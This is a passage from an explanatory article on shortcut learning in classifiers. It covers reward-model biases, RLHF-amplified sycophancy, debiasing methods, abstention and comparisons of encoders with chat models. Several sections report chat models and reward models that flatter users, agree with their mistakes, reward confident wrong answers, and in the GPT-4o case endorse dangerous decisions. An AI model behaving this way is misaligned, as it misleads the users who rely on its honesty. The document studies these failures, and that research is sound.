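A reward model takes a user's message and an answer, and gives the answer a single score. Developers usually build it like any other classifier, except that the added layer has one output instead of one per label. Its training labels record what people liked, whereas a toxicity filter's labels do not depend on whether anyone liked the filter's verdict.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the usual way to turn raters' choices between two answers into scores, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

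p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, with the two answers in place of two labels:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model scores two answers 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model gives the first answer a 73% chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose that answer and 1.31 if not. This loss works the same way as an ordinary classifier's, so a reward model can pick up shortcuts in the same way.

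If two answers differ only in that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 60% of the time, a reward model's loss is lowest when agreement adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the score. A model that learns this is correctly predicting the raters' choices. The problem arises when a developer uses the score to measure how good an answer is.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used the comparisons to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest,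 since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, it compared the scores of an answer that convincingly agreed with the user's mistake and one that corrected it. The agreeing answer scored higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing answers, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, while the brief corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but for the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

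Crowd workers also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no way to check the facts, and the false answers were persuasive. Flattery cannot explain their choices, because they did not hold the false beliefs.

A larger Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a general taste for flattery explains less than one might think. The researchers used a language model to rate how much each answer agreed with the user in three datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

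Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable. When users made correct factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in each of the first two collections. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred answers that disagreed with the user.

Agreement in these data resembles word overlap in MNLI. Users are often right, so answers that agree with them are often better, and a reward model can learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model trained on data full of correct claims may learn a broader link between agreement and reward, even if agreement in those data was rewarded for good reasons.

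Replacing human raters with a language model does not necessarily help. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model that judged answers by the written principles Anthropic gives Claude. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though those principles explicitly discourage it.

### Biases in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four recent ones and an older one built on the encoder DeBERTa. They took questions for which the reward model scored the right answer highest, added a right or wrong suggestion from the user, and checked whether the suggested answer now scored highest. Ideally, the right answer would still score highest whatever the user suggested.

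| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

DeBERTa agreed with wrong suggestions about as often as with right ones. Among the newer models, AllenAI's was nearly perfect when the user was right but agreed with more than half of the wrong suggestions. Skywork's three models share a training recipe but are built on different language models, and the choice of underlying model evidently matters a good deal.

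Length had a less predictable effect. Fein and colleagues tested whether models scored right answers to school mathematics problems above wrong ones, using a short and a padded version of each right answer. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the right answer was short, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

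All five models also gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated flatly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", even though the hedge was appropriate. When Fein and colleagues put the hedge in front of the right answer instead, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training a chat model on such scores encourages confident wording even when the answer is uncertain.

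Current tests cover many more of these cues. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists preferences for length, padding, formatting, emoji, exclamation marks and sycophancy, and reactions to hedging. The cues tend to occur together, which makes them hard to remove one at a time. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting for length is most likely to shift the pressure towards sycophancy and expressed confidence.

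### Surface patterns in RewardBench2

The tests used to rank reward models can contain cues too. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for such cues in RewardBench2, a standard test in which a reward model should score a chosen answer above rejected ones. They applied the first stages of UNMASK, which find patterns associated with a label, to each of the test's six parts separately.

| Part of RewardBench2 | Pattern in the answer | Goes with | Odds ratio |
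|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the question | Rejected | 2.0 |

In the sixth part, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

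The table shows correlations in the data and what a reward model could gain from using them. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on them, so the table does not show that a model uses these cues. In the Focus part, the figures imply that 82% of answers over 300 words were rejected, compared with about 42% of shorter answers. A reward model that judged answers only by length and scored longer ones lower would look accurate there, while one that favored long answers, as reward models traditionally have, would look inaccurate.

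Some of the patterns are legitimate. When someone asks for another person's private details, a good answer refuses, and refusals often contain an apology. In that setting, "sorry" is a relevant cue, closer to "awesome" in a favourable film review than to a director's name. The opening phrase in the Math part is more likely to be a spurious cue, since a wrong solution can begin with it just as easily.

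### From a biased score to a flattering chat model

A toxicity filter makes mistakes on comments that people happen to write. A reward model's mistakes are more dangerous, because developers train the chat model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training steers the chat model towards it.

Shapira and colleagues analyse this step mathematically. Developers usually maximise the reward while penalising the chat model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability for each answer is

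π(answer) ∝ π_base(answer) × exp(β × reward)

Here π_base is the model before this stage, and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Suppose also that agreeing answers score 0.41 higher, the gap a reward model would learn from raters who choose agreement in 60% of pairs.

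| β | How often the trained model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

A mild preference among raters can become near-constant agreement in the chat model, even though the reward model reproduced the raters' preference exactly.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(β × reward) than corrections do, where β reflects the strength of training. With gentle training, this means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. With strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough, even if corrections have a higher average reward. The effect disappears if the starting model never agrees with the false belief, because training then has no agreeing answers to amplify.

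By the same mathematics, training can also reduce sycophancy, and Sharma and colleagues observed both increases and decreases. They sampled up to 32 answers to each prompt from a model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This made the model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. During one stage of its own training, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give warmer feedback on texts that users said they liked. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

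Sycophancy can also arise after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, without changing the models, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 chat models.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model was praising trivial remarks and endorsing dangerous decisions. The company blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal had weakened the influence of the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check.

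## What reduces shortcuts and confident errors?

A developer who finds a shortcut can change the training so that the classifier relies on it less, or keep the classifier as it is and withhold labels that are likely to be wrong.

### Product of experts

A product of experts combines two models by multiplying their probabilities. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used this to steer a classifier away from a known cue. They first trained a weak model that saw only the cue, such as how many of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. Then they trained the main model on the full text, but calculated the loss from the combined prediction:

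p_combined(label | text) ∝ p_main(label | text) × p_weak(label | cue)

The weak model stays fixed during this second stage, and the main model labels new texts alone.

In MNLI, for example, the word-overlap rule is right for 89% of the pairs it covers. If the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.89 for each of 100 such pairs, and the main model is still undecided, the combined probability is also 0.89. Each of the 89 entailed pairs then pushes the main model towards the rule with a strength of 0.11, and each of the 11 exceptions pushes against it with a strength of 0.89. Both totals are about 9.8, so they cancel out. In ordinary training, each push would start at 0.5, giving totals of 44.5 towards the rule and 5.5 against it.

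If the main model memorises the 11 exceptions, they stop offsetting the other 89 pairs, and training reinforces the rule again.

The formula also assumes that, for a given label, the cue is independent of the rest of the text. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't. They added a token to MNLI hypotheses that usually indicated the correct label, and a second token that showed when the first was random. When the first token was random, the main model gave the label it indicated a probability of only 22.5%, compared with an average of 33% for an unbiased model, because it had learned to cancel out the weak model's bad predictions. Letting the main model adjust the weak one's influence solved this problem, but on some other tasks the main model then ignored the weak model and learned the cue itself.

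Someone has to identify the cue before building such a weak model. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by training the weak model on the ordinary task, so that it learns the cues without anyone specifying them. However, it may also learn genuine features that are easy to pick up.

### Balanced groups and repeated mistakes

An encoder's vectors may contain the information a classifier needs even if the last layer gives the cue too much weight. Last-layer retraining, a method from Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, therefore keeps the fine-tuned encoder fixed and replaces only the last layer:

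1. Divide the training texts into groups by label and by whether they contain the cue.
2. Draw the same number of texts from each group.
3. Train a new last layer on this balanced sample.

Suppose a training set has 450 favourable and 50 unfavourable reviews that name a certain director, and 250 of each that don't. A balanced sample has 50 reviews from each of these four groups. Half of the reviews that name the director in this sample are favourable, so the name no longer predicts the label. The sample uses only 200 of the 1,000 reviews, so it is better suited to training one layer than a whole encoder.

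Another method, known as "just train twice", does not need groups. The developer trains a model, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model that counts those examples *k* times:

loss = Σ (loss on examples the first model got right) + *k* · Σ (loss on examples it got wrong)

In the earlier example of 100 film reviews, the director's name pointed to the wrong label in ten. If the first model relied on the name and got those ten wrong, setting *k* to 9 would give them the same total weight as the other 90. But if the first model has memorised the exceptions, it gets them right, and they are left off the list of mistakes. The list can also include texts that annotators mislabelled, and the second model's training would then give extra weight to wrong labels.

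### Which method works best?

Ravuru and Srivastava compared these methods using the cues that UNMASK had found. Their weak model's only input was which cues were present. They also tested a reweighted version of the product of experts, which gave more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. The table shows overall accuracy on HANS and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, averaged over three training runs.

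| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Reweighted product of experts | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | no gain | no gain | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole model retrained on balanced groups | 56.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
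| Upweighting the first model's errors | 58.2% | 72.5% | – | – |

The reweighted product of experts did best on HANS, and BERT lost no more than 1.2 points on MNLI. But even this BERT model accepted most false entailments. It rejected 55% of the lexical overlap cases, 19% of the subsequence cases and 35% of the constituent cases. The lexical overlap figure varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points.

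On CivilComments, last-layer retraining did best and the reweighted product of experts did worst. BERT's overall accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. Its worst-group accuracy was slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported with hand-labelled groups.

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the kind of shortcut. In NLI, the cues are patterns of wording and grammar spread over three labels, and a new last layer can do little about them if the encoder stays the same. In CivilComments, the cues are mostly words that point to a single label, "toxic". The encoder already separates toxic from harmless comments fairly well, so adjusting the last layer's weights is enough.

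The balance of labels may also matter. Most comments in CivilComments are not toxic, but half of those in the balanced sample are, so retraining makes the classifier more likely to flag a comment. This should improve accuracy on BERT's worst group after standard training, which was toxic comments that mention Christians. MNLI's labels are already about equally common, so balancing them doesn't help in this way.

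The product of experts has a different problem on CivilComments, where the cues include insults such as "idiot" that are real evidence of toxicity. If the weak model accounts for the insults, the main model gets less training signal from them. BERT's accuracy averaged over all 16 groups was 77.6% with the product of experts and 77.7% with standard training, so the method mostly moved errors from some groups to others.

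Upweighting errors helped BERT on HANS but made RoBERTa slightly worse. Ravuru and Srivastava left it out on CivilComments because BERT's error rate of about 3% left too few errors to upweight when training the second model.

A more drastic method erases the directions in the encoder's vectors that correspond to the cues. This lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points. On film reviews, where the "cues" were words such as "excellent", it reduced accuracy from 92% to 72%. Last-layer retraining with the same words barely changed accuracy, which is the desired result when there is no shortcut to remove.

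### Invariant risk minimisation

If a cue is more reliable in some data sources than in others, a developer can use that variation to expose it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the training data into such sources, called environments, and looks for a classifier that suits all of them equally well. The usual version minimises

Σ over environments *e* of [R_e + λ · (slope of R_e with respect to *w*, at *w* = 1)²]

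R_e is the average loss in environment *e*, *w* is a number that multiplies all the classifier's scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying scores by *w* is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/*w*, so the penalty is zero only if the best temperature is 1 in every environment.

Suppose a cue matches the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, while a real feature matches it 80% of the time in both. The two are equally predictive on the combined data. A classifier that used only the cue, with 80% confidence, would be overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. With two labels, the slopes would be about 0.14 and −0.14, so the classifier would be penalized in both environments. It would not be penalized if it used the real feature with 80% confidence instead.

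Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on three kinds of shortcut:

- **Label-generated:** the label itself produces the cue. The researchers inserted a token that usually matched the label.
- **Confounding:** a hidden third factor influences both the label and the cue.
- **Selection bias:** the cue and the label are linked only because of which texts ended up in the data set.

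They used two training environments in which the cue's reliability differed, and reversed the cue in the test data. Each cell gives test accuracy with standard training, then with IRM.

| Shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 12% → 67% | 42% → 80% | 15% → 73% |
| Confounding | 50% → 64% | 24% → 70% | 62% → 69% |
| Selection bias | 54% → 72% | 76% → 84% | 21% → 70% |

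IRM helped in all nine cases. On data like the training set, where the cue still worked, it cost 2 to 12 points.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires that the spurious cue's reliability vary between environments while the real signal's stays the same. Small differences in the cue's reliability were often enough for IRM to help, but with no difference it amounts to standard training. When the label shapes the text, as a film's genre shapes its plot summary, each label must also be equally common across environments.

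These conditions are hard to check without knowing the cue. Grunenwald and colleagues knew the cue and built their environments around it, but a developer might only have reviews from different years or countries. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier NLI study in which IRM helped little when MNLI's genres served as environments, and more when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

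Two further experiments used more natural cues. In one, the classifier chose between two professions for the subject of a biography, and gender was a misleading cue in the test data. IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%. But for attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose only from 8% to 47%, still below chance.

The other experiment planted the names of Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler in film reviews, much as Eshuijs and colleagues had done. With standard training, accuracy was 76% on the original reviews and 57% with a misleading actor. With a strong IRM penalty, it was 72% and 67%. The gap narrowed partly because opposite changes for favourable and unfavourable reviews cancelled out.

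All of these classifiers had a frozen DistilBERT encoder and a single trainable layer, so the results do not show whether IRM works when the whole encoder is fine-tuned. A model with more trainable parameters has more ways to keep the IRM penalty low while still using the cue.

### Editing and balancing the training data

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can add edited copies of training texts. Srikanth and Rudinger's premises about the girl and her ox were test examples, but similar edits can serve for training. An editor keeps the hypothesis and rewrites the premise so that the correct label changes. If every hypothesis appears once with each of the three labels, then

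p(label | hypothesis) = 1/3

for every label, whatever words the hypothesis contains. A classifier can then fit the data only by using the premise.

Edits can introduce new cues, much as McCoy and colleagues' extra passive sentences gave BERT a new shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava kept GPT-4o's edits out of their training data partly for this reason. They also cite Nitish Joshi and He He's finding that the benefit of edited data depends on what the edits change.

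No amount of balancing can remove every spurious correlation, Schwartz and Stanovsky argue, because balancing single words leaves misleading pairs and balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. They illustrate the second problem with a task in which the input is two digits and the label is 1 if they differ:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 0 |

Each digit in each position appears equally often with both labels, so neither digit alone predicts the label. Balancing the pairs of digits as well would require adding every input again with the opposite label, which would make the labels impossible to predict from the inputs.

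There may be a useful point between the two extremes, but Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt anyone could find it. They describe an arms race in which researchers filter out examples that current models find easy, and stronger models then solve the rest. The first models scored 47% on HellaSWAG, a filtered data set, and later ones scored 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky suspect the later models found subtler cues, although scores would also rise if models got better at the task itself.

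They accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations, and they support it for social biases such as links between gender and profession. For other cues, their recommendations include letting a model decline to answer, because a model that must always choose a label has "nothing to lose" by guessing from a cue.

### Withholding a label

The simplest way to let a classifier abstain is to set a confidence threshold and have a person label any text for which the classifier's confidence is below it. Raising the threshold should lower the error rate, but it leaves more texts for people to label.

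Of the 1,000 texts the earlier classifier labelled, 500 had an average confidence of 98%, 300 had 80% and 200 had 60%. For simplicity, we assume each text had exactly its group's average confidence.

| Threshold | Share of texts answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 185 | 18.5% |
| 70% | 80% | 125 | 15.6% |
| 90% | 50% | 50 | 10.0% |

Plotting the last column against the second gives a risk-coverage curve. If the classifier ranked its answers perfectly, all 185 mistakes would have the lowest confidence, and it could answer the other 81.5% of the texts without an error.

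The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. With two labels, temperature scaling does not change that ranking, so it cannot improve the curve. It can only make a threshold easier to choose.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift*, tested whether a model's confidence still ranks correct answers above wrong ones on unfamiliar text. They trained BERT on about 1,000 sentences from American company filings to label each token as part of the name of a person, organisation or place, or as none of these. They then tested it on other filings, on financial news and on tweets about any subject. They measured the ranking with AUROC, the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

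| Test sentences | F1 | AUROC of confidence | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 70.3% | 0.92 | 10.2 |
| Financial news | 38.3% | 0.63 | 7.1 |
| Tweets | 24.1% | 0.62 | 7.4 |

On filings, a threshold worked very well. About 67% of the names BERT marked were right, but among the half with the highest confidence 98.7% were. On news and tweets, confidence said little about which answers were right. Calibration error was lower there than on filings, so a developer who checked only ECE would have missed the problem. (With about 300 sentences per test, the ECE figures are rough.)

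Zheng and colleagues also plotted risk-coverage curves for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small text generator they had tuned for the same task. On filings, it made errors in 34.3% of all sentences, but in fewer than 2% of the 40% it was most confident about. On news, the error rate fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25% when it answered only a small share of the sentences. On tweets, it made errors in about 95% of sentences, and no confidence threshold left a usefully large set of good answers.

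The tweets are an extreme test because they differ from filings in subject, period and annotation as well as style. But the generator's mistakes on them look like the result of a shortcut. It kept marking prominent capitalised words as names, and gave the same wrong answers each time the researchers sampled five outputs.

### Shortcuts above the threshold

A confidence threshold can fail on familiar text too, because a strong cue raises confidence whether or not it points to the right label. In the example used to introduce worst-group accuracy, the classifier got 69 of 1,000 reviews wrong, including 39 of the 500 that name the director. Suppose the director's name raises its confidence to 97%, and its confidence on the other reviews is 85%.

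With a 90% confidence threshold, the classifier classifies only the reviews that name the director, and its error rate rises from 6.9% to 7.8%. It still classifies all 30 unfavourable reviews that it got wrong because of the name, so the people who check uncertain cases never see them.

Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on SST-2 a sentence whose writer says that, to their "great surprise", a film was different from what they had expected. The model labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, although it doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. Three methods for explaining predictions each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. No practical confidence threshold would have caught this error, though one example cannot show how common such errors are.

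A confidence threshold works best with a training method that weakens the shortcut, because the rest of the text can then offset a misleading cue and lower the classifier's confidence.

### Recognising unfamiliar texts

Zheng and colleagues recommend screening out very unfamiliar texts before applying a threshold, although they did not build such a screen. One way is to measure how far a text's vector is from those of the training texts. If h is the new text's vector, μ_k is the average vector for label *k*, and Σ describes how the training vectors vary around their averages, a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

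distance = min over *k* of √[(h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)]

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text is from the training average, giving more weight to differences in directions where the training texts vary little. A difference of 2 units adds little to the distance if training texts typically vary by 2 units in that direction, but a lot if they typically vary by 0.1. The developer sets a cut-off using held-out familiar texts and sends any text beyond it to a person.

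Unlike softmax confidence, this distance can show that a text is far from every label. But it depends on the encoder keeping familiar and unfamiliar texts apart. In He and colleagues' maps of RoBERTa's vectors, texts from different sources became much harder to tell apart after fine-tuning. Distance also doesn't reveal when a classifier uses a shortcut on an ordinary text. For example, an unfavourable review that names the director may be very similar to the training reviews.

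Another approach is to train the classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, had no unfamiliar texts to train on, so they made artificial inputs. They took the vectors that represent a training text's tokens at BERT's input and shifted them in the direction that most increased the loss, far enough to leave the region that real texts occupy. They also made milder inputs by moving one training text slightly towards another and mixing their labels in a ratio of 9 to 1. The full loss was

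loss = cross-entropy + λ_on · (error on the mild inputs) − λ_off · H(output on the shifted inputs)

H is entropy, which is highest when all labels have the same probability, so the last term rewards the classifier for spreading its probability evenly over the labels when an input is strange.

Kong and colleagues trained BERT on newsgroup posts and tested whether they could detect unfamiliar texts by the model's low confidence. They averaged the detection F1 score over all confidence thresholds up to 50%, so a classifier that is more than 50% confident about every text scores zero.

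| Training | Film reviews as unfamiliar texts | Posts on five unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 32.6 | 6.6 |
| Kong and colleagues' method | 63.9 | 9.7 |

The two columns come from separate classifiers, one trained on all 20 topics and the other on 15. The new method also reduced the 20-topic classifier's ECE on familiar posts from 11.6 to 4.4 points, with almost no change in accuracy. Removing the shifted inputs lowered the score most on the film reviews, where it fell to 43.9.

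The second column is closer to what many developers face, since customers may raise a new kind of complaint in the same style as the old ones. Even the best method in these tests detected such texts poorly.

### Conformal prediction

A classifier can also hedge by returning several labels. Conformal prediction chooses how many so that the correct label is in the set with a probability the developer specifies, such as 90%:

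1. Run the classifier on *n* labelled texts that it did not train on. Give each text a score of 1 minus the probability of its correct label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% guarantee, take the score in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, and call it *q*.
3. For a new text, return every label whose probability is at least 1 − *q*.

With 99 labelled texts, *q* is the 90th score. If *q* is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. The guitarist example, with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, gets the single label "entailment". A pair with probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 gets two labels, and the developer can send that pair to a person.

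The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, but only on average over all texts. The correct label may be included much less often for a group of texts with a misleading cue. In the example of 1,000 reviews, the top label alone would be correct 93.1% of the time, which meets a 90% target, but only 40% of the time for unfavourable reviews that name the director.

The method also assumes that the new text and the *n* labelled texts are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. This is true if they are random draws from the same source, but not after a distribution shift.

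The earlier classifier judges reviews only by the director's name, always with 90% confidence. If the name matches the label in 90 of the 99 labelled texts, the 90th score is 0.1, so every set contains only the label the name suggests. If the name later matches the label only 10% of the time, the sets contain the correct label 10% of the time, not the guaranteed 90%. Labelling 99 new reviews and repeating the procedure would restore the guarantee, but *q* would then almost certainly be 0.9, in which case every set would contain both labels.

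## Do chat models do better on the same tasks?

Encoders and prompted chat models are hard to compare fairly, because the encoder has usually trained on thousands of labelled examples of the task and the chat model has seen few or none. For example, Valdes Gonzalez found encoders competitive with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the encoders had trained on 25,000 film reviews for one task and 560,000 encyclopedia entries for another. The chat models got a description of the labels and, at most, a few examples of each label.

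### Six data sets, three methods

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, compared three ways of classifying the same texts. They fine-tuned four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa, ERNIE and ELECTRA) with 100 to 125 million parameters each. They also prompted two chat models without examples, Qwen2.5-7B for Chinese and Llama 3 8B for English. Finally, they trained probes on the chat models' internal vectors, leaving the models themselves unchanged. They trained the probes and the encoders on the same 70% of each data set.

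The table gives F1 scores, with the best encoder and the best probe for each data set. The GPT-4o scores come from an earlier study of the hate-speech data.

| Data set | Encoder | Probe | Prompted 7–8B model | Prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hate speech | 89.4 | 82.1 | 65.9 | 79.6 |
| The same, disguised with emoji | 84.9 | 78.5 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| The same, disguised with homophones | 84.7 | 76.4 | 59.3 | 74.1 |
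| Legal text in source code | 96.0 | 92.4 | 81.7 | – |
| Malicious code | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.3 | – |
| True and false statements | 75.8 | 90.0 | 86.2 | – |

Even the worst of the four encoders beat every other method on all three hate-speech sets. Zhang and colleagues explain that people disguise insults in regular ways, so a model can learn the substitutions from labelled examples. Labelled examples help much less with telling true statements from false ones, because a new statement may concern a fact that no example mentions. The model must have learned that fact in earlier training, and a chat model is trained on far more text than BERT. Zhang and colleagues report that the pattern held on the wider range of tasks they added for the version in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a language-processing conference.

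Zhang and colleagues also credit the encoders' success on hate speech to bidirectional attention, but their experiment cannot separate this from the effect of training. Adding a probe to Qwen raised its F1 on these sets by 16 to 17 points, about two thirds of the encoders' lead over the prompted model. The other 6 to 8 points might come from bidirectional attention, or from fine-tuning, which adjusts all of an encoder's weights, while a probe adjusts none of Qwen's. Fine-tuning Qwen would have helped settle this, but they left it out because of the cost.

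### Posts that name their own label

*Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) is a more recent comparison that includes a leading commercial model and tests for a shortcut. It uses posts from four Reddit forums, on anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and suicidal thoughts, and labels each post with the forum it came from. As a result, 69.3% of the posts labelled "anxiety" contain that word or a variant.

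On the original posts, the best commercial model had an F1 of 0.846 for anxiety without any training on the task. An encoder of 110 million parameters, pretrained on mental-health text and fine-tuned on about 30,000 posts, reached 0.831. When Huynh and Pham deleted the names of all four conditions from the posts, the models' scores fell by 8.6 to 25.4 points. A prompted commercial model lost the least, and a fine-tuned text generator with 3 billion parameters lost the most, even more than a simple classifier based on word counts.

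Some loss is reasonable, since a person who writes about "my anxiety" has given real evidence about the topic. But that applies to every model in the test, so it does not explain why the fine-tuned generator lost so much more than the prompted model. Fine-tuning does improve ordinary scores, and Huynh and Pham cite an earlier study of the same data in which it raised the F1 of Llama 3 8B from 0.74 to 0.86. Their own results suggest that part of such a gain can come from learning to look for one word.

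They also point out that a chat model may refuse to label a sensitive text, whereas an encoder always returns a label. A test that counts refusals as wrong labels can make the chat model look worse at the task than it is.

### Large models and shortcuts in 2024

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested chat models on sentence pairs from HANS, the test of whether models infer entailment from word overlap. The table shows how often each model rejected a false entailment. It compares the chat models' results, from prompts without examples, with Ravuru and Srivastava's results for fine-tuned encoders.

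| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Gemini-Pro, prompted | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

On ordinary MNLI pairs, GPT-4 scored 85.6% and BERT 84.6%, so MNLI accuracy would not have revealed the difference between them. HANS has been public since 2019, so GPT-4's training text may have included it. The other chat models did much worse. Llama 2 13B was as bad as BERT on two of the three heuristics, although it was not fine-tuned on MNLI for the test.

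Asking a model to reason step by step usually helped. It raised GPT-4's score on the constituent heuristic from 80% to 94%, but lowered its score on subsequences from 73.5% to 61.3%. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini-Pro was given a sentence saying that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers, and after four numbered steps it incorrectly concluded that the professor recommended them.

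Adding examples to the prompt could make performance worse. With three ordinary MNLI pairs as examples, Llama 2 70B accepted at least 96% of the false entailments for every heuristic, while its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. Yuan and colleagues suspect that models pick up biases from the examples.

They also conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. Their figures support this for the Llama 2 models when the prompt contained examples. Without examples, the 13B model did worst and the 70B model did better than the 7B one on all three heuristics.

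Planted cues affected GPT-4 too. When Yuan and colleagues added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses, which should leave the label unchanged, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. It also answered "contradiction" more often, as expected of a model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction. The test is slightly flawed because one of the six added phrases, "and history never change", is not obviously true, so a careful reader might no longer accept the hypothesis.

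When Yuan and colleagues prompted the models for confidence scores, the scores rarely fell below 60% and were often far above the models' accuracy. The gap was larger on pairs with misleading cues than on ordinary pairs, so the chat models of 2024 both relied on shortcuts and were overconfident.

### Size, training objective and fitting

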